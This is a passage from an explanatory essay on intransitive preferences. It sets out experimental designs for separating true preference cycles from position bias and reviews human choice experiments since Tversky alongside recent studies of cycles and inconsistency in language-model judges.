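Statistical tests can show that choice probabilities form a cycle, but not what produced it. Position bias can produce the 60% cycle if A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A. With 100 judgments per pair, the item shown first then wins 180 of 300 comparisons. Testing that count against an even split gives a statistic of 12.1, the same as the test of Bradley–Terry. The data therefore support position bias just as well as a preference cycle, and the evaluator has to change the experiment to distinguish them.

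The first step is to repeat each pair, with the pairs in random order. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* describes a test in which monkeys chose repeatedly between amounts of a reward, with the three pairs presented in random order. The order matters because a judge's standards may drift. If the judge compares A with B on Monday, B with C on Tuesday and C with A on Wednesday, a change of standard between days can look like a cycle.

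The evaluator should also show each pair equally often in both orders and record the results for each order separately. If A wins 60% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second, its overall rate is 50%, and the strong position effect is visible only in the separate results. A cycle due to the items themselves should appear in the results for both orders.

The evaluator should use the same wording for all three pairs, because a different question can bring in a different criterion. If a cycle appears, the evaluator can repeat all three pairs with a new wording that has the same meaning. Changing the wording for only one pair would mix the effect of the wording with that of the items.

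If the judgments come from several people or models, the evaluator should build a separate table for each judge before pooling them. A cycle in the pooled table that appears in none of the separate tables is a Condorcet cycle. This check needs enough judgments from each judge. If 100 people each judge every pair once, a cycle in one person's answers could easily be chance.

Finally, one can have the judge compare the same items on one criterion at a time. For the three explanations of how to descale a kettle, the expected rankings are A > B > C on accuracy, C > A > B on completeness, and B > C > A on brevity. If these rankings are stable while the overall verdicts still form a cycle, the cycle arises when the judge combines the criteria. If position bias caused the cycle, the same cycle should appear on every criterion where the answers are close.

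| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Chance around one order | The cycle breaks up as repetitions accumulate, and separate runs produce different cycles. |
| Position bias | The cycle persists while the order of presentation stays the same, reverses when every pair is swapped, and disappears when both orders appear equally often. |
| A quirk of wording | The cycle persists under one wording but not under others with the same meaning. |
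| Judges who disagree | The pooled table has a cycle, but the separate tables don't. |
| One judge whose ranking changes over time | The cycle appears when the evaluator pools sessions, but not within a session in which the ranking stays fixed. |
| A trade-off that depends on the pair | The cycle survives repetition, swapping and rewording in a single judge, but disappears when the judge uses one criterion. |

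These patterns are clearest when a cycle has only one cause. Position bias can strengthen a cycle that the criteria also produce, and balancing the order would then shrink the cycle without removing it. Exact ties are another exception, because repeating the judgments doesn't make their cycles rarer. Their win rates will settle near 50%, so the evaluator should check the rates as well as the majorities.

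With a single judge, it can be hard to tell a mixture of orderings from a trade-off that depends on the pair. Chawla and colleagues compare mixtures with a single ordering in language models, but a better fit for the mixture doesn't rule out a pair-dependent rule. Keeping the three judgments from each pass through the three pairs together helps distinguish the two. Suppose the judge uses the three rankings from the Condorcet paradox equally often. No pass will contain a cycle if the judge keeps one ranking for the whole pass, but a third of passes will if the judge draws a new ranking for each comparison. A judge who always applies the same pair-dependent rule without error will produce the cycle in every pass.

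Testing criteria one at a time also has weaknesses. A judge told to consider only accuracy may still be swayed by length, and the instruction may lead the judge to notice errors that played no part in the overall verdict. The evaluator should at least confirm that the winner of each overall comparison wins on some listed criterion. If C beats A overall but loses to A on every criterion, the rubric is missing a criterion or the judge has made an error. Even a perfect match between the criteria and the overall verdicts doesn't show which rule the judge used, since counting the criteria each option wins and following the criterion with the largest gap can both turn stable rankings into a cycle.

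## What did experiments on people find?

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked students to choose between potential partners described by intelligence, looks and wealth. Some students' choices formed a cycle, and May argued that in many economic situations no utility scale could represent people's preferences, even approximately. But each student made each comparison only once, so a cycle might have been a slip that the student wouldn't repeat. Tversky (1969) listed May's experiment among several that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

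### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, and did not try to measure how common they are. He used five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value (chance × prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
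| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in odds between A and E is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose E over A.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who chose this way in a short trial. They came back once a week for five weeks and compared each pair 20 times in all. He mixed in pairs of other gambles so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

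Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Every violation went in the direction he had predicted. Participant 1 chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%. When interviewed afterwards, another participant described the predicted rule almost exactly. He was asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, and said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

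Tversky tested these people on new choices, so the screening doesn't undermine the claim that they cycled. But because they were screened, the result of six out of eight doesn't show how common cycles are among people in general.

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 of them and designed the applicants' scores around the gap in ability that each person seemed to ignore. The majority choices were circular in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% he expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. But each person saw each pair only three times, which is too few to establish that any one person's preferences were circular.

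### Two reanalyses

Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity by setting each choice rate that violated it to 50% and measuring how much worse the fit became. He judged significance using the standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong when the best-fitting rates lie on the edge of what the hypothesis permits, as a rate of 50% does. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, repeated the test with the correct distribution. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant.

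Few researchers noticed Iverson and Falmagne's paper. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of it over 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

Regenwetter and colleagues then asked whether a mixture of orderings could explain Tversky's data. The three choice probabilities round a loop can't sum to more than 2 under any mixture. Participant 1's rates for A over C, C over E, and E over A sum to 2.15, which is over the limit but could easily be chance with 20 choices per pair (p = 0.34). Participant 3's rates for A over D, D over E, and E over A sum to 2.35, the only clear violation among the eight participants (p = 0.01). Participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05).

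They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened people. Each person chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair from three sets. The first set was Tversky's with prizes adjusted for inflation, the second had gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One person significantly violated the mixture model on each of the two cash sets, and nobody did on the third.

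Regenwetter and colleagues attribute these results to the false alarms expected from a 5% test. That explains the number of violations, but both came from the same person, each with a p-value below 0.01. If the mixture model held for everyone and the two tests were independent, the chance that any of the 18 people would get two p-values below 0.01 would be under 0.2%. This person's choices probably didn't fit the model, but not necessarily because of a cycle. The experiment didn't allow ties, so indifference between some of the gambles could also have caused a misfit.

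The new experiment also shows that counting circular triads is a poor way to tell whether choices fit the mixture model. Regenwetter and colleagues divided each person's choices into 20 passes through the pairs, which gave 200 triples per set of gambles. The two sets of choices that violated the model contained 29 and 46 circular triads, while one that fitted it adequately contained 55.

Their test has limited power to detect mild cycles. In simulations where the mixture model was false, the test rejected it 76.6% of the time. But they drew the simulated choice probabilities at random from everything outside the model, including cases far from any mixture, so a person who cycles only some of the time would be harder to detect.

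### Birnbaum's objection

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but argued that choice rates alone can't settle the question. He imagined two people who each go through three pairs 100 times.

| Preferences in one pass | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C from best to worst | 33 | 0 |
| C, A, B from best to worst | 33 | 0 |
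| B, C, A from best to worst | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Overall rate of A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Overall rate of B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Overall rate of C over A** | 67% | 66% |

The first person never has cyclic preferences and the second always does, yet their choice rates are almost identical and both satisfy the limit of 2. Distinguishing them requires the choices within each pass, but only the overall rates survive for Tversky's participants.

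Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's preferences, cyclic or not, stay fixed during a block of trials, but that the person sometimes makes a mistake. The experimenter shows each pair twice in a block and estimates the error rate from how often the two answers differ. If a person makes an error with probability e each time, the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%.

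Repeating the choices separates errors from real cycles. Suppose the error rate is 10% for all three pairs. Someone whose true order is A, B, C will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in about 8% of passes through the pairs, but will do so twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone who really has those cyclic preferences will show them twice in a row 53% of the time.

The two sides also disagreed about Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that repeated choices are independent. Birnbaum found that for 15 of their 18 participants, passes close together in time resembled each other more than passes far apart. This suggests that people's preferences drifted during the experiment. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) responded in *Reply* that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown error rates and gave results that did not replicate within a participant.

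Looking at whole passes can reveal a possible cycle that the mixture test misses. In the new experiment, Participant 4 usually chose the gamble with a $25.20 prize over the one with $23.80, $26.60 over $25.20, and $28.00 over $26.60, but chose $23.80 over $28.00. Tversky predicted this pattern, and all four choices appeared together in 12 of the 20 passes. The mixture test gave a p-value of 0.09. Birnbaum calculated that if the person drew a ranking independently for each choice, the chance of 12 or more such passes would be at most 0.008. He still considered the result uncertain, because he could have picked any four of the five gambles.

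Birnbaum also doubted Tversky's explanation of the cycles, the lexicographic semiorder, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. Someone who does this should ignore a feature on which the gambles are equal. Birnbaum reports a test in which one gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25 and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25, with the same chance of the larger amount in both. When that chance was 5%, 95% of people chose the first gamble. When it was 95%, only 7% did. The shared probability affected their choices, so most people were not comparing these gambles feature by feature.

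He suggested instead that two discs with nearly equal black areas might look identical. A person could then value each gamble as a whole and still choose in a cycle, because they would treat the odds as equal for neighbouring gambles but not for distant ones. On this account, Tversky's cycles come from how he displayed the odds. These cycles would still be systematic, so more repetitions wouldn't remove them, but printing the odds as numbers might.

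### Cycles from regret

Economists looked for cycles predicted by a different theory, regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden published in 1982. In this theory, people compare what each gamble would pay in each possible outcome, and large differences count disproportionately. Each outcome therefore serves as a criterion. The following gambles have three equally likely outcomes.

| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
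|---|---|---|---|
| X | £15 | £15 | £3 |
| Y | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Z | £27 | £5 | £5 |

Someone who picks the gamble that pays more in most outcomes will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Someone who is mainly concerned with the largest difference can cycle the other way:

1. Y beats X, because £10 is much better than £3.
2. Z beats Y, because £27 is much better than £10.
3. X beats Z if going from £5 to £15 matters more than going from £15 to £27.

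Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, reported significantly more cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts than in the other direction. They argued that this imbalance showed the cycles were not just noise.

The argument is weaker if some choices are harder than others. Suppose everyone's true order is A, B, C, and people make errors 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 20% of the time on A against C. Then about 18% of passes will form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and only 0.2% will form the reverse. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive Cycles*, explained cyclic choices by unequal errors of this kind and found no support for intransitive preferences. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this explanation required some error rates above 25%.

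Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles to produce the first cycle, which comes from counting outcomes. They gave 100 people 11 sets of three gambles, including X, Y and Z above. Each person compared every pair twice and ranked the gambles between the two comparisons. Butler and Pogrebna report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on chance.

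Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, but in the opposite direction to the one Butler and Pogrebna had predicted. For X, Y and Z, 26 of the 100 people chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z in both rounds. Nobody showed the predicted cycle in both rounds. Regret theory fits these cycles better than counting outcomes does.

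Guessing on one pair can't explain the 26 repeated cycles. If people had been sure about two pairs and guessed on the third, about as many would have repeated the transitive pattern that differs from the cycle only on that third pair. For each of the three pairs, at most two people repeated that pattern.

Birnbaum's model estimates that 51% of people truly had this cycle, with a confidence interval from 40% to 62%. That estimate is less reliable than the count of 26, because the model fits this set badly. It assumes people's preferences stay the same in both rounds, but 59 people showed the cycle in the first round and only 39 in the second. Ranking the gambles between rounds may have led some people to choose more consistently. The model fits the other two sets well and gives estimates of 34% and 38%.

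The reply *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* accepts that the true-and-error model is logically coherent but notes that not everyone thinks it is uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

### How common are stable cycles?

Most experiments that allow for errors find very few people with stable cycles. In one study, 327 people chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with much larger prizes. Birnbaum reports that only about 1% of them had truly cyclic preferences on the three gambles analysed. *Dominance and transitivity* reports a violation rate of about 3% after correcting for error. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) looked for cycles that two models of risky choice predict and found that few people repeated them. They could not reject the hypothesis that every participant had transitive preferences.

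Another experiment, *Risky decision making*, tested whether a known mistake leads to cycles. Many undergraduates choose gamble C over gamble A, even though A is better in every respect, because the description hides A's advantage. If the same students noticed that A is better than a simpler gamble B, and that B is better than C, their choices would form a cycle. The experiment replicated the mistake, but very few students, if any, had truly cyclic preferences.

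Butler and Pogrebna's gambles stand out from these results. Birnbaum estimates that, averaged over all 11 sets, 18% of people had the cycle that was most common for X, Y and Z. The results therefore depend a great deal on the design of the items, as Tversky had already found when he changed the gaps between gambles. He gave 36 new students a single session with three sets of gambles and counted how many chose the larger prize in most pairs of neighbouring gambles but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Thirteen did so with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps in odds, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prizes.

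These rates come from choices between gambles, usually with small or hypothetical prizes, and people may cycle at a different rate when judging essays or job applicants. Tversky's experiment with college applicants is closer to those tasks, but he selected the participants and tailored the applicants to them.

Pooled choices from many people can't reveal how many of them have cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 pooled datasets, including May's. The choice rates fell outside what a mixture of orderings permits in only 12 of them, and only four of those violations were significant. But a good fit doesn't show that the individuals were transitive, because pooling can hide real cycles as well as create Condorcet cycles. In an example from Birnbaum, a third of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a third have the reverse cycle, and a third rank the gambles X, Y,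 Z. Across the whole group, two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer X to Z. These pooled rates satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

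## What has been found in language-model judges?

Published rates of intransitivity in LLM judges range from under 1% to more than 50%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Some count only preference cycles, some also count inconsistent ties, and some report how many documents or sets of answers contain at least one violation.

### Cycles and inconsistent ties

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions for ranking language models. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's win rate determines its rank. Xu and colleagues, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether judges' preferences are transitive enough for this ranking method to work. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both at temperature zero, to judge answers from 20 models. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders,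 twice per order, and they averaged its four preferences. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

The two judges were compared on four sets of three models. Models labelled close in the table were less than 4 points apart on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and the others were at least 11 points apart. The cycle columns were calculated without the tie band, so even the slightest preference counts as a win.

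| Three models, best to worst | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, worst far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when all three models were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a much higher rate throughout, but nearly all of its violations involved ties. It often picked an answer because of the answer's position, so averaging its judgments over both orders put its preference near 50%, where a tiny difference decides whether a pair counts as a tie. A judge with one score per answer and a threshold can produce intransitive ties, as with the cups of coffee.

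Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo formed cycles on at most 2% of instructions, whereas coin flips would give 25%. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, still ordered the answers once the position effect had cancelled out. If so, the judge was transitive because it consistently favored something other than quality.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also found that most violations came from ties. They used 580 questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, two collections of test prompts for chatbots, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. They recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, so every change caused by position became a tie. Even their "circular" category includes triples that are not cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C.

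The headline rates are high because they count sets of four or five answers. Llama-3.2-3B violated transitivity in 54.7% of sets of five, GPT-4o in 24.3% and Llama-3.1-70B in 15.2%. A set of five contains ten triples, and a violation in any one of them makes the whole set count as a violation. If violations in different triples were independent, these rates would correspond to about 8%, 3% and 2% of triples.

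When Wang and colleagues added up the judge's probabilities from both orders instead of recording a tie, the rates for sets of five fell to 17.8%, 6.0% and 4.4%. Since the judges and answers were the same, much of the original inconsistency came from how the evaluator combined the two verdicts.

### How much comes from position bias?

When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from the three close models, it preferred the same answer in both orders in only about 60% of comparisons. On 217 of the 805 instructions, all three preferences stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Xu and colleagues found 23 cycles among these models, 22 of them on the 588 instructions where swapping the answers changed at least one preference.

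This doesn't prove that position bias caused the 22 cycles. Swapping the order of two answers is most likely to change the verdict when they are nearly equal, which is also when noise around a single scale produces the most cycles. Changing the procedure gives better evidence. For GPT-4-Turbo, showing each pair in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer violations than showing it in one random order. Some of that reduction could come from averaging out random error, in addition to position bias.

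Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, because some violations remained when every comparison was stable. For the three close models, the evidence is one cycle in 217 instructions. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", but this is a conjecture, as no experiment identified the criteria. Both judges are also several generations old.

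A further experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that position bias is the only cause of cycles. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing raised the number of instructions with three stable comparisons from 217 to 301, but also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. If position bias were the only cause, cycles should have become rarer. Giving the judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions, without asking for reasoning, left the number of cycles at 23. The checklist specified what to look for but not how to weigh the items against each other, so the result doesn't show whether a weighting rule would reduce cycles.

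Results conflict on whether reasoning makes judges more consistent. Wang and colleagues found transitivity violations in 44.6% of sets of four answers for a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary version. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss-120b became more consistent at higher reasoning settings. The models and measures differ, so it is unclear whether reasoning generally makes cycles more common.

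Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on 650 questions with six answers each. In an easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In a hard set, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question.

They used two measures. The first is the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, contradict each other. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Cycles raise this number, but so do position bias and random error. Each contradictory pair requires at least one change whatever the ranking, so multiplying the share of such pairs by 15, the number of pairs, gives the smallest number of changes they require.

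| Judge, hard set | Contradictory pairs | Verdicts to change per question | Minimum due to contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6% | 6.36 | 5.94 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| Human annotators | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

For GPT-5-Chat, contradictory pairs account for all but 0.16 of the 6.70 changes. Overruling a pair on which the judge gave the same answer twice takes two changes, so at most about one question in twelve requires it. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, at most one question in six does. The stable verdicts therefore almost always fit a single ranking. But this count may leave out some cycles, because a contradictory pair can go either way in the ranking, and another experiment might have settled it in the direction that completes a cycle.

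The human figures combine disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators. On the easy set, the share of contradictory pairs was only 7.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 14.3% for GPT-5-Chat. These are the most recent proprietary judges in the studies described here, but both date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current frontier models.

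Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. The share of contradictory pairs fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent fell by 11.0%.

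This is weak evidence for criteria that change from pair to pair. A contradictory pair consists of the same two answers in a different order, so fixing it doesn't show that the judge had been using different criteria for different pairs. If it had been, the other contradictions should have fallen too. But they must have grown, because contradictory pairs account for nearly all of the second measure and fell by a larger percentage than the total. This may be because a judge with more stable verdicts has more verdicts that can conflict with one another.

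### Cycles on a single criterion

If all cycles came from trading off several criteria, a judge with one criterion would produce none. Gupta and Kumar (2026) partly test this in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. They used eight summaries of each of 30 articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1) compared every pair of summaries of the same article three times on each criterion. Each prompt named only one criterion (coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance), and the judge had to pick a winner.

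On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and criterion, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar describe this as widespread inconsistency that the low averages conceal.

Much of the contrast between the rate of cycles per triple and the share of articles with a cycle arises because eight summaries form 56 triples. A rate of 0.8% therefore means about one cycle for every two articles. If cycles were spread at random, about 36% of articles would have one, close to the 33% observed for Llama on coherence. At Mistral's 4.1%, about 90% of articles would have one, but only 50% did, so Mistral's cycles were clustered in fewer articles than expected by chance. A single inconsistent judgment can cause such a cluster, since reversing the result between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles.

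On one article, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples were cyclic. Coin flips would give 14 on average, so the judge may have been choosing at random. Gupta and Kumar say that cycles cluster where the summaries differ only subtly, and that SummEval's summaries are all about equally fluent. Llama and Qwen also had cycles on more articles for fluency than for any other criterion. Noise around one scale would produce all of these results.

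These results show that a judge can produce cycles without being asked to trade off several criteria. Several criteria may still be involved, because coherence might cover both the order of the sentences and whether they stay on topic, and length might also influence the judge. Gupta and Kumar did not ask for overall verdicts on the same summaries, so we can't tell how many more cycles a conflict between the four criteria would have produced. They also don't describe swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias may have affected the counts.

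Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on 120 ArenaHard questions, with separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Each of three judges violated transitivity in 17% to 20% of triples, averaged over the three criteria. Llama-3.1-70B violated it in 44.7% of sets of four answers, compared with 7.2% when it judged overall quality in the main experiment. Naming a single criterion clearly didn't make the judge transitive, but it may not have caused the increase, because the questions and answers differed between the two experiments and both rates include ties.

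### Rankings that depend on the opponent

Cycles on individual instructions don't necessarily lead to a cycle among the models overall. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions to get a win rate for each pair of the 20 models, and found no cycle among these averages. When they used only one call per comparison, with the answers in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude-3-Opus, and Claude-3-Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

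Even without a cycle, the ranking depended on the baseline. Using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of these rankings.

These findings are compatible because they concern different strengths of transitivity. If strong stochastic transitivity held, a higher-ranked model would do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so changing the baseline could not reverse their order. Weak stochastic transitivity rules out only cycles in the majority results, so it allows such reversals. Chance can also reverse the order of two closely matched models, since the standard error of a win rate over 805 instructions is up to about 1.8 percentage points.

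Xu and colleagues also describe a mild departure from Bradley–Terry as a violation of transitivity. When GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were compared with each other, each won half the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied exactly, the rates violate the strong form, which would require GPT-4o to beat Claude-3-Opus at least 72% of the time. If the 50% is rounded and GPT-4-Turbo won slightly more than half, the strong form holds too.

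A judge's average preferences over many instructions can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when the judge follows it exactly on each instruction. Suppose models A, B and C are equal on one instruction. On another, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90%, so under Bradley–Terry A beats C 98.8%. Averaged over the two instructions, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 74.4%, but Bradley–Terry would predict 84.5% for A against C from the first two averages. The mismatch arises because the gaps between the models differ across instructions, and there is no cycle.

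### Testing whether one ordering is enough

Chawla and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies in language models' judgments reflect several orderings rather than noise around one. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items (1,225 pairs). The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the more populous of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars.

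Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

1. Rank the items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. In every triple, call the items A, B and C in that order. Calculate how far A's win rate over C falls below the larger of the other two rates, counting zero if it doesn't fall below. Average this shortfall over all triples.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the win rate for a pair from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls when the gap grows and equals 50% when the gap is zero.
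4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve. If the real shortfall is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, reject the idea that one scale with this kind of noise produced the data.

The test rejected this idea for nearly every combination of model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

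Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each combination of wording and order. The median excess of violations over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Pooling different wordings or orders therefore doesn't fully explain the violations.

They conclude that no single utility can explain the results, however noisy the choices. That conclusion is too strong, because their curve gives the same win rate to every pair with the same utility gap. A single scale can violate strong stochastic transitivity if judgments of some items vary more than judgments of others, as in the example of the experimental short story. The test rules out only a single scale with equal noise, and most of the cases that fail it could still have a single order.

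The test also uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this mathematically for scores that are close together. City populations may not meet this condition, since a model that knows the answers will almost always pick the larger of two cities with very different populations.

The control for labels may also have a gap. Each item appeared with a random letter, but the published procedure draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording, order and repetition. Suppose the model tends to choose items labelled with earlier letters of the alphabet. If item A gets an earlier letter than B in one comparison, B an earlier letter than C in another, and C an earlier letter than A in the third, the result is a false cycle like those position bias can produce. Swapping the order would not remove this cycle, because the letter moves with the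 item, but drawing new letters each time a pair is shown would.

### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each component has its own set of scores and a weight, which is the probability that the judge uses it for a given comparison. The model also allows for guessing. If a component guesses a share α of the time, its choice probability is

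p(A,B) = α/2 + (1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry probability of A over B).

The overall choice probability is the weighted average of these probabilities. With one component, the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry plus guessing. It can produce a cycle only with several components, and then only within the limit of 2 that applies to any mixture of orderings.

Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of components, which accounts for their weights. Two components with equal weights count as 2, but two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

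| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0* | 1.1 |

The asterisks mark fits with poor convergence, so those numbers are less reliable. The highest counts may also be less reliable, because in simulations with known answers the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five.

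A model with more components can fit noise more easily, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. They divided the 1,225 pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the win rates in the fifth, repeating this for each group. The mixture matched or beat the single-component models in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

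This is good evidence that ordinary Bradley–Terry misses some structure in the choices, but weaker evidence that the structure consists of several orderings. Every single-component model in the comparison had equal noise for all items, so a model with one scale and a separate noise level for each item might predict just as well. Four of the seven models also had two or more effective components on the cities task, where the extra components did little to improve predictions.

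### Do several components mean several objectives?

The moral dilemmas best support reading the components as different values. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine, the largest component (59% weight) favoured protecting children and pregnant women. Another (26%) favoured protecting law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Both look like recognisable moral positions. But the votes came from many people, so we would expect several orderings even if each person had only one.

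The language models' results are harder to interpret. Gemma 4 31B had only one component, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the largest human component. Gemma 3 12B had two, but neither matched either of these human positions. The fit does not show that its two components represent separate values.

City populations are a useful check because they have one true order and the question names one criterion, so a model has no reason to switch between objectives. Yet four of the seven models had between 2.2 and 4.9 effective components. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest city, 3rd in two components and 41st in the one with the most weight. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the average triple.

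A simpler explanation is that the model was unsure how large Denver is. If it sometimes overestimates the population and sometimes underestimates it, Denver is like the experimental short story. The mixture accounts for this variation by adding components that place Denver differently. Chawla and colleagues themselves call the pattern on factual tasks "structured confusion" and attribute the components on moral dilemmas and jokes to competing values. But similar uncertainty could affect a judge's view of a joke or a moral dilemma, and the number of components doesn't show which explanation is right.

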